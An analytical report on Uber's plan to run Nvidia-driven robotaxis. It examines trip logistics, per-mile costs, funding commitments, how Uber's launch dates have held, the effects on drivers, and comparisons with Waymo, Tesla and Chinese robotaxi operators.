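### One trip

A passenger would request a ride in the Uber app, and Uber's software would choose between a human driver and a robotaxi. On its November 2025 earnings call, Uber described this as a "hybrid future", with both in a single marketplace. The software can choose a robotaxi only if the whole trip falls within the car's operational design domain. If the cars aren't allowed into an airport, for example, human drivers will get all the airport rides.

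Passengers have limited control over which kind of car arrives. Waymo's cars are available through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, but riders can't be sure of getting one. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the experience a "crapshoot" for that reason, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

Uber may have a reason to choose a free robotaxi over a human driver. Human drivers cover their own costs while they wait, but an idle robotaxi costs its owner money. If Uber owns the cars, or guarantees their owner a minimum income, it will lose money every time a human driver gets a trip that a waiting robotaxi could have taken.

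Pickup is harder for a robotaxi than for a human driver, who can phone the passenger or pull into a driveway. Motional's service in Las Vegas began with designated stops along the Strip, according to an Uber announcement. Uber (2026) acknowledged on its August 2026 earnings call that robotaxis are still somewhat slower than human drivers. That annoys passengers and limits how many trips a car can make in a day.

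If the car gets stuck, it needs help from remote staff. In most robotaxi services, these people look at the camera images and tell the car what it may do, such as cross a solid line to pass a broken-down truck, but they don't steer. Nvidia knows its own software best, so it would be the natural choice to provide this help, but it could also hire a contractor.

After a trip, someone has to check the car for lost phones and spilled drinks, and plug it in when the battery is low. Companies that rent cars to Uber's human drivers now also run autonomous fleets for Uber, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview about Uber's strategy. These companies could probably look after the Nvidia cars too.

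| Job | With a human driver | In the Uber and Nvidia plan |
|---|---|---|
| Booking and payment | Uber | Uber |
| Choosing which car to send | Uber | Uber |
| Driving | Driver | Nvidia's software, with an operator at first |
| Getting a stuck car moving | Driver | Not disclosed |
| Charging and cleaning | Driver | Not disclosed; probably a fleet company |
| Buying the car | Driver, or a company that rents it to them | Not disclosed |

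### Why Uber buys driving software

Uber began building its own driving software in 2015 and later gave up. The program ran into trouble well before the fatal crash in Arizona. Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets in a case centered on Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo executive whom Uber had hired. In March 2017, one of Uber's self-driving Volvos flipped over in a collision in Tempe, Arizona, Maxwell notes.

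The fatal crash, also in Tempe, came a year later. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected the victim, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It named the distracted safety operator as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. In December 2020, Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a competing self-driving company, and invested $400 million in it in exchange for a stake.

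Khosrowshahi now argues that Uber doesn't need its own software because many companies will have good software. In remarks published with its August results, Uber (2026) compared driving software to AI language models. A few years ago, many people expected a single model to win, but there are now several strong ones, some open. If driving software develops the same way, competition will push down its price, and Uber will be able to choose the best developer for each city.

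The comparison is only partly convincing. An app developer can often switch language models in an afternoon, but Uber would need cars with different sensors, new permits and months of local testing to switch driving software. A company whose driving software already works well in Los Angeles would therefore be in a strong position when its contract came up for renewal, even with plenty of competitors elsewhere.

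### How each company earns money

Uber earns a share of each fare. The carmaker earns money by selling the car, and Nvidia by selling the computers inside it. The car's owner keeps the rest of the fare after paying everyone else, and takes the loss if there are too few passengers.

Uber and Nvidia have not published their terms. Nvidia could charge for DRIVE AV once per car, by the mile, or as a share of the fare. The choice decides who bears the risk. Nvidia would get paid a fee per car even if the service failed, whereas a share of fares would earn it little until the cars were busy and give it a strong interest in removing the operators.

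Uber would prefer not to own many cars. TBPN Digest reports that private equity firms and lenders will probably finance the vehicles, as they do for rental fleets. Nobody has much data on how long a robotaxi lasts or what it is worth second-hand, so early investors will probably ask for high returns or for guarantees from Uber.

Giving Alpamayo away makes sense for Nvidia because it earns most of its money from hardware. A developer who adapts Alpamayo needs processors to train it, more processors to test it in simulation, and a chip to run it in the car, all of which Nvidia sells. The developer could use another company's chips, but Nvidia has already fitted Alpamayo 2 Edge onto Thor.

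The chips in the cars are a small part of what Nvidia could earn. If the two Thor chips in each car cost about $6,000, the price of two similar modules for robots, 100,000 robotaxis would bring Nvidia $600 million over several years. It could earn much more from the data centers that dozens of developers use to train their models. Giving away the model helps competitors of Nvidia's DRIVE AV, but most of them are also Nvidia's customers.

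Nvidia gets free testing as well. Outside researchers ran several of the studies that found mismatches between Alpamayo's reasoning and its driving, and they could do so only because the model is open. DRIVE AV is not free, so the Uber plan also lets Nvidia find out whether it can sell driving software as well as chips.

### The $10 billion and the 120,000 vehicles

In August 2026, Uber said it expected to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles "over the coming years", and that its partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network. The two figures appear close together in Uber's remarks but measure different things, so the $10 billion is not a budget for the 120,000 vehicles.

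Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on the earnings call that the $10 billion covers two kinds of spending. One is buying shares in companies that develop driving software, with later payments tied to milestones. The other is practical support for the business, such as depots, fleet operations and promises to carmakers that someone will buy their cars. Most of the money goes to deals Uber had announced over the previous year or so.

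The total is about equal to the free cash flow Uber generated in the year to June 2026, so the company can afford it over several years. But Uber is also acquiring the delivery company Delivery Hero and normally aims to spend about half its free cash flow on share buybacks. Krishnamurthy said that partners had raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber invested, though some of that money might have come without Uber's investment.

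At $75,000 each, the 120,000 vehicles would cost $9 billion, which would leave almost nothing for shares and depots. Other investors will therefore have to buy most of the vehicles, and Uber says it is looking for them.

Most of these vehicles also don't seem to use Nvidia's driving software. The planned Lucid fleet has grown from 20,000 to at least 35,000 vehicles, and the carmaker Rivian could supply up to 50,000, according to Maxwell. Lucid's cars use Nuro's software, and Rivian is developing its own. If Uber counts both orders in full, they make up 85,000 of the 120,000, leaving at most 35,000 for Nvidia and all other software developers combined.

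Some of the orders are also uncertain. In August, an analyst asked whether Lucid could still deliver after recent bad news about the company. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was cutting costs and that the program was on course. Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid, so it has reason to help the company and to sound confident about it.

Uber's short-term forecasts are much smaller. In November, Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of 2026, ABC Bourse reported. Uber forecasts more than 2,000 for the end of 2027, according to Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026).

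Given that forecast, Uber evidently doesn't expect thousands of driverless Nvidia cars by the end of 2027. The total of about 2,000 would have to include Nvidia's cars in Los Angeles and San Francisco as well as those of Nuro, Motional, Waymo and everyone else. There could be more Nvidia cars with operators, since those may not count as fully autonomous.

### What a mile would cost

Neither company has published a cost per mile for the planned service, but a rough estimate shows which costs matter. Uber gave two of the figures below on the August call. The rest are assumptions.

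| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | $75,000 | Middle of Uber's $70,000–80,000 range for the Lucid; may exclude the self-driving equipment |
| Trips per day | 25 | Low end of Uber's "mid to high 20s, low 30s" |
| Life of the car | 5 years, 300 working days a year | Assumption |
| Interest | $10 per working day | Assumption: 8% a year on half the price |
| Insurance, depot, cleaning and remote staff | $90 per working day | Assumption |
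| Electricity, tires and repairs | $0.20 per mile driven | Assumption |
| Length of a trip | 5 miles | Assumption |
| Miles driven without a passenger | 40% of all miles | Assumption |

Spread over 1,500 working days, the car costs $50 a day. Interest and the other daily costs bring the total to $150, whether or not anyone rides in it. The running cost is $0.20 for every mile driven, but passengers pay for only 60 percent of the miles, so it comes to $0.33 per paid mile. The total cost per paid mile is:

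cost = F/(n·d) + v/(1 − e)

Here *F* is the fixed cost per day, *n* is the number of trips, *d* is the length of each trip, *v* is the running cost per mile, and *e* is the share of miles driven empty. For 25 trips, this gives 150/125 + 0.20/0.6, or $1.53.

| Trips per day | Paid miles per day | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | $3.33 |
| 15 | 75 | $2.33 |
| 20 | 100 | $1.83 |
| 25 | 125 | $1.53 |
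| 30 | 150 | $1.33 |

These costs leave out Uber's share of the fare and anything Nvidia charges for its software. If we also assume that passengers pay $2.50 per mile, a car making 25 trips a day brings in about $120 more than it costs, for Uber, Nvidia and the owner to divide. At 15 trips the surplus is only about $12, and at 10 the car loses money.

How busy the car is matters more than its purchase price. Doubling the price, as an S-Class with all its equipment might, would add $0.48 to the cost per paid mile at 25 trips. Falling to 15 trips would add $0.80.

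A busy car also wears out sooner. At 25 trips a day, it would drive more than 300,000 miles in five years, a lot for any car. If it lasted only 200,000 miles, the cost per paid mile would rise by more than 20 cents.

A safety operator costs more than everything else combined. At an assumed $30 an hour for 12 hours a day, the operator adds $2.88 per paid mile, bringing the total to about $4.40. At the assumed fare, each car would then lose roughly $240 a day before paying Uber or Nvidia anything. Running 100 of these cars in each of the 28 cities for six months would lose about $100 million.

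That is a lot of money for a startup, but only about 1 percent of what Uber has pledged, so Uber and Nvidia could afford to keep operators in the cars for longer than planned if the software weren't ready. The losses would be larger in California because the companies probably couldn't charge fares there at that stage.

In November 2025, Khosrowshahi told Uber's investors that autonomous vehicles would not be profitable for a few years, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*. In August 2026, the company still hadn't told investors how much the program would reduce its earnings.

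### How Uber's other launch dates have held

Uber's programs with other software developers are the best available evidence of how reliable its dates are. Several of these developers had years of experience with driverless cars before they partnered with Uber, so their launches should, if anything, be easier than Nvidia's.

| Program | Earlier plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
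| Lucid and Nuro, Bay Area | Public launch in 2026 | Driverless tests; public launch planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | Summer 2026 | Reportedly began in mid-November |
| Wayve and Nissan, Tokyo | Pilot by late 2026 | Does not appear to have started |
| Autobrains, Munich | Late 2026 | Does not appear to have started |
| Zoox, Los Angeles | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |

The Lucid and Nuro launch has slipped by a few months at most, but AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) lists employee rides and fleet production as steps remaining before the public launch. The quarter ends on March 31, so the companies have less than four months for both.

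Zoox was about two months late, although it already had working robotaxis. The reason isn't public, but Zoox didn't get federal approval to charge for rides in its cars until July, so the delay may have had little to do with how well the cars drive.

Motional is the clearest success, having removed its operators in Las Vegas within a year. Tokyo and Munich still have a few weeks left, and a pilot with a handful of cars can start at short notice. In August, Uber still planned to launch in Tokyo by the end of the year.

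Uber has a better record on its total number of cities. In November 2025, it expected to have autonomous vehicles in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, according to TipRanks' *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. By August it had raised the forecast to as many as 15. Uber can miss individual dates and still reach a total like this because it has many partners, and a new one can make up for a late one. In the 28-city plan, a new partner couldn't make up for a delay in Nvidia's software, because all the cities depend on it.

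Even a delay of two or three months in the first launches would make the rest of the Nvidia schedule noticeably harder. If Los Angeles and San Francisco opened at the end of September 2027 instead of June, and each city needed six months with operators, the companies would have to open 2.9 cities a month, up from 2.2, to finish by the end of 2028.

### Whether a software developer needs Uber

Uber's main argument to developers is that its app keeps their cars busier. Demand for rides rises and falls sharply during the day. A company with its own app must either buy enough cars for Friday night and leave most of them idle on Tuesday morning, or buy fewer and make passengers wait on Friday. On Uber, human drivers can cover the peaks, so a smaller robotaxi fleet can stay busy all week.

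Uber says robotaxis on its network are at least 30 percent busier than those on standalone apps, TBPN Digest reports. Suppose the car in the cost example makes 20 trips a day on the developer's own app and 26 on Uber, at $2.50 per mile. The owner would earn the same either way if Uber took 20 percent of the fare. If Uber took more, the developer would do better on its own app, unless the app is expensive to run.

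The 30 percent figure probably overstates the long-term advantage. Uber's robotaxi fleets are mostly small, and a small fleet on a popular app is almost always busy because there are many more riders than cars. A standalone service with thousands of cars in one city has to serve the less convenient trips too. If Uber's advantage were 10 percent, the owner in the example would break even with Uber taking just 8 percent.

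Waymo has decided it can partly do without Uber. It will take bookings for Austin and Atlanta in its own app from January 2028, although Uber plans to keep listing Waymo's cars while their agreement lasts, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). Zoox is also keeping its own app in the cities where it works with Uber. A developer with its own app sets its own prices, deals directly with passengers and can guarantee them a robotaxi. Once it has enough cars and customers in a city, it has less reason to share fares with Uber.

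Uber expects many developers to offer rides both through their own apps and on Uber's network, as hotels take bookings on their own sites and through travel agencies. That seems plausible, at least for developers with small fleets. Uber also says its share of the ride-hailing market in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, where Waymo has its own app, was higher in August 2026 than a year earlier. But Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the US markets where Uber had cut prices most, so its share might have fallen without the cuts.

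Nvidia is less likely than Waymo to bypass Uber. It has no ride-hailing app, so it needs another company to find passengers, and it sells to nearly every company it would compete with if it launched an app. The larger risk for Uber is that Nvidia sells the same driving software to other apps, as it has already agreed to do with Bolt in Europe. A carmaker could also use Nvidia's software to run its own service. Uber would then compete on price and waiting times against apps with equally good cars.

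In February 2026, Uber told investors that autonomous vehicles would unlock a "multi-trillion dollar opportunity" for the company. That depends heavily on Uber keeping a good share of each fare, which it should be able to do if several developers offer similar software. But if one developer is clearly better, passengers will look for its cars, and the developer can ask for most of the money.

### What happens to human drivers

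So far, there are too few robotaxis to have much effect on Uber's drivers overall. If 700 cars each made 28 trips a day, they would complete about 137,000 trips a week, or about 0.05 percent of the roughly 300 million trips Uber handles weekly. Uber reported a record 10.2 million drivers and couriers in the second quarter of 2026. They earned more than $25 billion that quarter, or about $2,450 each, an average that includes many part-time workers and many in low-income countries.

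Drivers in particular cities could lose work even if these worldwide totals don't show it. Assuming a full-time driver makes 20 trips a day, 100 robotaxis making 28 trips a day each would do the work of 140 drivers. Most drivers in a large city would notice several thousand robotaxis, but not 100.

Uber says this needn't happen because robotaxis bring in new customers. Its executives suggested in February 2026 that the cars in Austin and Atlanta had increased total demand rather than taking trips from human drivers, according to PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides*. Tourists and curious locals take robotaxi rides they wouldn't otherwise have taken, but some of that interest will fade. Uber also has an interest in making this claim, because it needs both its drivers and its robotaxi partners to stay.

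The shared marketplace could also change which trips are left for drivers. If Uber sends robotaxis first and uses people to cover peak demand, drivers will get more of their work on weekend nights and in places the robotaxis can't go, and fewer trips at other times and places. Some part-time drivers might not mind, but someone who drives 50 hours a week could lose much of their income even if the number of drivers on Uber kept growing.

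If all 120,000 vehicles arrived and each made 28 trips a day, they would complete about 23.5 million trips a week, or 8 percent of Uber's current total. Their share of rides in large cities would be much higher, because Uber's total includes food deliveries and trips in places with no robotaxis. Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that lawmakers' concerns about job losses were real.

Drivers' hourly earnings in Austin and Atlanta before and after the robotaxis arrived would be much better evidence than a worldwide count of drivers. Uber has those figures but does not appear to have published them.

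## How the plan compares with Waymo and Tesla

Waymo sells driverless rides in 15 US cities, and Tesla sells them in seven. As of early December 2026, Uber's Nvidia-driven fleet has not opened in any city.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Nvidia-driven Uber fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with public driverless rides | 15 (late October) | 7 (early November) | 0 |
| Cars | 4,488 (November) | Over 1,300, some with a human driver or monitor (December 2) | 0 in service |
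| Paid rides a week | Over 500,000 (November) | Not published | 0 |
| Driverless miles a week | About 6 million (late November) | 558,000 (best week up to mid-October) | 0 |
| Next cities | 15 more in the US, plus London and Tokyo | Phoenix and Las Vegas, from a January list | Los Angeles and San Francisco, then 26 unnamed cities |

Waymo's city count comes from *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its ride count comes from a company statement quoted in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Its car count comes from a recall of its entire driverless fleet, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That count may include cars that were in testing or waiting at a depot.

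Tesla's fleet is harder to count. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the figure of 1,300 comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies on crowd-sourced sightings and public data. The figure doesn't show how many of the cars run without a safety operator. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities where cars run without one: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. 闫's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) counts eight, presumably because it includes the Bay Area, where Tesla's cars have had human drivers.

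City counts for Waymo vary too. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives the total after these launches as 14, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives it as 13 metropolitan areas.

Waymo's three largest markets had roughly 70 percent of its fleet. Herger cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but just over 50 each in Houston and Orlando. If Uber and Nvidia started in each of their 28 cities with about as many cars as Waymo has in Houston, they would need only about 1,400 in total.

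### Three ways to build a robotaxi

Waymo develops its own driving software, sensors and computers, and installs them in cars made by other companies. Its cars use lidar, radar, cameras and a detailed, premade map of lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. The software compares the sensor data with the map to work out exactly where the car is, so it can focus on what the map doesn't contain, such as pedestrians and other cars.

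The best argument for this approach is that it has worked for Waymo, which has the longest driverless record in the United States and far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The map also lets the car prepare for a junction before its sensors can detect it.

The drawbacks of Waymo's approach are that every car needs expensive sensors, and that Waymo has to map a city before it opens there and then keep the map up to date. Mapping is not always what delays a launch, though. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides within months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

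Growth is also expensive. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Hong. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Tesla makes both the car and the software, and relies on cameras. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, argues that the company has proved wrong the experts who thought lidar, radar and detailed maps were necessary. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quotes him as saying, "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras." Tesla's cars had by then driven 380,000 miles without a monitor on board, which is far too little to settle the question, because human drivers average one police-reported injury crash in about two million miles.

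Tesla has a stronger case on cost and manufacturing. Cameras are cheap, and the company doesn't need to map each street in detail before it starts service in a city. Its Texas factory can make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. At full capacity, the factory would need less than two weeks to build as many cars as Waymo has in its fleet.

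Tesla may not be able to put all its Cybercabs on the road. The US safety regulator, NHTSA, sent the company 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab to federal standards, with answers due by October 30. If cameras aren't enough, Tesla would also have to add other sensors to a very large number of cars. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that a camera-only system will reach a limit before it is as safe as Waymo's.

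Nvidia plans to supply the computers and driving software for cars that other companies build. Nvidia's Hyperion design has radar and lidar as well as cameras, so its hardware is closer to Waymo's than to Tesla's. Nvidia does not appear to have said how detailed a map the Uber cars will need, so it is hard to estimate how much work each new city will take.

If this approach succeeds, Nvidia could grow faster than either rival because several carmakers could build its robotaxis at once. It could also spread its development costs over ordinary cars with driver assistance, and it doesn't have to build a factory or find passengers. But the S-Class is so far the only car publicly linked to both Uber and Nvidia's Level 4 software, so the plan doesn't yet have the advantage of several carmakers.

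Dividing the work among several companies makes each change slower. Waymo can move a sensor and retrain its software on its own, while Nvidia would need the carmaker to change the bodywork and has to adapt its software to each new vehicle. When a robotaxi fails, the carmaker, Nvidia, Uber and the fleet operator may also disagree about who is at fault.

### How long Waymo took

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It didn't get permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, almost three years later. Waymo took about six years to reach 15 cities and spent most of that time on the first few.

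| Date | Cities with public driverless rides | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 1 | Not published |
| August 2024 | 3 | Over 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 4 | 250,000 |
| Early February 2026 | 6 | Over 400,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 11 | 500,000 |
| Late October to November 2026 | 15 | Over 500,000 |

The 2024 ride figure comes from Quartz, which noted that Waymo had doubled its weekly rides since May of that year. Most of the later figures come from FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts and the data behind them.

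Waymo has clearly sped up, adding nine cities from early February to late October 2026, or about one a month. The Uber and Nvidia schedule requires 1.4 openings a month even if no city has an operator period, and 2.2 if each city has a six-month one. Waymo came close to 2.2 a month in the spring but added only four cities in the next six months.

Waymo has also shortened the time between opening a city and serving everyone there. In Dallas, this took six months. Waymo began with people from a waiting list in February and let anyone book from August 4, according to its *From the road* (2026). San Diego and Tampa took six weeks. They opened at the start of September, and a later Waymo post announced that anyone could book there from October 14. This is good evidence that later cities can go faster, and the best support in Waymo's record for the 28-city schedule.

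Still, Waymo is likely to miss its own targets for 2026. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November Waymo was still reporting "more than half a million". In its February funding announcement, Waymo (2026) also said it was laying the groundwork for service in more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. That wording allows for some delay, but Fortune (2026) took it as a plan to launch in 20 new cities, and Waymo had opened in about half that many by late October.

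Waymo's actual ride count could be well above 500,000. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000, partly because driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. But miles have recently been a poor guide to rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, while its rides fell by 3 percent. Nearly 48 percent of the third-quarter miles had no passenger, up from 41 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas.

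California rides rose to a record 357,000 a week in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only about 8 percent above the previous weekly peak in April.

Waymo has had particular trouble on freeways. It stopped using them in May after its cars drove into construction zones, and returned in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed section near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Starting November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere, Popa reported.

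A similar fault in Nvidia's software could interrupt service in every city at once, and a two-month pause would take up a ninth of an 18-month schedule.

### How Tesla's dates have held

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has a long record of robotaxi forecasts. The early ones were badly wrong.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
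| January 2025: paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began that month, with an employee in the car |
| July 2025: service for perhaps half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Austin, plus Bay Area cars with human drivers |
| Early 2026: seven new areas during 2026 | Six new cities by early November |

As late as February 2026, EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) called Austin Tesla's only real robotaxi market. Tesla has since come close to its target for new areas, though it does not appear to have opened in Phoenix or Las Vegas, both on its original list. Its forecasts seem to have become more accurate once it had a working service and was planning only a few months ahead. Uber and Nvidia set their 2028 target before they had any service.

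Tesla took longer to remove its safety monitors than to open its service. It began running some Austin rides without a monitor in January 2026, seven months after the launch. But around the middle of the year, Electrek reported that only 14 of the Tesla robotaxis seen on the road in the previous week, across all its markets, were operating unsupervised. Texas had authorized 42 Tesla cars for driverless service, compared with 577 of Waymo's. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

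That is about 14 months after the first public rides. If every city in the Uber and Nvidia plan took that long, the last one would have to open by the end of October 2027, only four months after Los Angeles.

Once Tesla was ready to remove the monitors, it grew very quickly. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its total of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to a million by September 3. The total reached almost two million by the end of that month. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that it didn't make clear whether these included supervised driving. If they were all unsupervised, Tesla must have averaged about a million miles a week since mid-October, nearly twice its best week up to then, which is possible at its recent rate of growth.

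Musk has declared victory over Waymo in Austin. Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles there in the week ending October 18, while Waymo averaged 406,000 a week from April to June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Nationally, Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles as Tesla, even on those older figures.

### Can a newcomer catch up?

Past launches give good reason to doubt the 28-city schedule. In the 18 months from early May 2025 to early November 2026, the two leading US companies made 18 city launches combined, with Waymo adding 11 cities and Tesla opening its first seven. Uber and Nvidia would need 26 in the 18 months after their first launch, on four continents, with software that has no public driverless record. Waymo, by comparison, had driven 271 million miles without a human operator by the end of June 2026, according to Lambert.

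Experience matters because many failures appear only in a large fleet. Waymo had been running driverless cars for years when some of them drove into freeway construction zones, and its first fix didn't fully solve the problem. A newcomer will probably have similar problems, and some that Waymo solved long ago.

Tesla's growth is the best reply to the doubters. Tesla started with about a dozen supervised cars in June 2025 and had driverless service in seven cities less than 17 months later. Waymo spent its first 17 months of public driverless service in the Phoenix area. Later entrants can learn from Waymo's mistakes and train better AI models than it had in 2020, and several states now have clear rules for robotaxis.

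Tesla, however, is an unusually well-prepared newcomer. Besides its customers' supervised driving, it had its own factories and app. It also opened mainly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states, Kothari notes. Nvidia and Uber plan to start in California.

Uber offers Nvidia some help that Tesla lacked. It has passengers in thousands of cities and can use local fleet companies to prepare several cities at the same time. If the software worked equally well everywhere, the companies could launch small services in many cities at once. Nvidia could therefore plausibly match Tesla's current seven cities by the end of 2028, but reaching 28 driverless cities would require a pace no US company has come near.

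### Waymo as Uber's partner and rival

Waymo is both one of Uber's most important robotaxi suppliers and its strongest robotaxi competitor. Bloomberg estimates that by September 2026 Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin and 200 in Atlanta, the two cities where passengers book its cars through Uber. Uber expects to have about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its network at the end of the year, so Waymo probably supplies most of them.

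This gives Uber a strong reason to support Nvidia. If Waymo left, Uber would lose most of its current driverless fleet. Another developer's software would give Uber a replacement, and a better bargaining position even if Waymo stayed.

Uber has also claimed that robotaxis help its business overall. In late 2025, Khosrowshahi said growth in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was more than twice that in the rest of the United States, according to Molla's *Uber says it’s doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*. But Waymo had just over 100 cars in Austin and "dozens" in Atlanta that September. Such small fleets could not have produced much of the growth directly, so other differences between the cities probably account for most of it.

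The Nvidia cars are due to start in Los Angeles and the Bay Area, Waymo's two largest markets, where it takes bookings in its own app. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Waymo was expanding its coverage in both. Passengers there in mid-2027 will be able to choose between a Waymo with nobody at the wheel and an Uber with either a human driver or an Nvidia-driven car with an operator, so Uber will need to offer lower fares or shorter waits.

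Waymo's figures give some support to Uber's claim that its network keeps robotaxis busier. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides across 4,488 cars work out to about 16 rides per car per day, compared with the mid-20s or more that Uber reports for robotaxis on its network. Waymo's real figure is probably higher, because 500,000 is a minimum and some of the cars may not be in service. But close to half of Waymo's California miles are driven without passengers, so it could use its fleet much better.

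### The Chinese operators

US rules keep Chinese robotaxis out of Los Angeles and San Francisco, but Chinese companies are serious competitors for the plan's cities elsewhere. The main ones are WeRide, Pony.ai and Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, as many as Waymo had reported that April. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

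All three have agreements with Uber. Baidu agreed in July 2025 to supply thousands of cars for markets outside the United States and mainland China, and WeRide began driverless commercial rides on Uber's network in Abu Dhabi that November. Uber's robotaxi plans for 2026 and 2027, as quoted by TipRanks, included service in Dubai, London and Munich and expansion in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

An Nvidia-driven car in one of these cities could therefore compete with a Chinese robotaxi in the same Uber app. Competition would be especially heavy in London, where Waymo plans to open and Uber has announced plans for trials with both Wayve and Baidu.

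Price may be the Chinese companies' greatest strength. In 2024, Baidu put the cost of its RT6 robotaxi at less than $30,000, far below the price of an S-Class even without self-driving equipment. Import duties and changes for local markets would raise that cost, and some governments may restrict Chinese cars over data security, as the United States has. In countries that allow them, Nvidia's software would have to be clearly better or work in a much cheaper car to compete.

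Even the Chinese operators' plans to expand abroad have been slower than Nvidia's. In May 2025, WeRide and Uber announced 15 additional cities over five years, or one every four months. Nvidia also earns money from some of these competitors, because WeRide's newest robotaxi uses Nvidia's Thor chips and Pony.ai's uses the older Orin.
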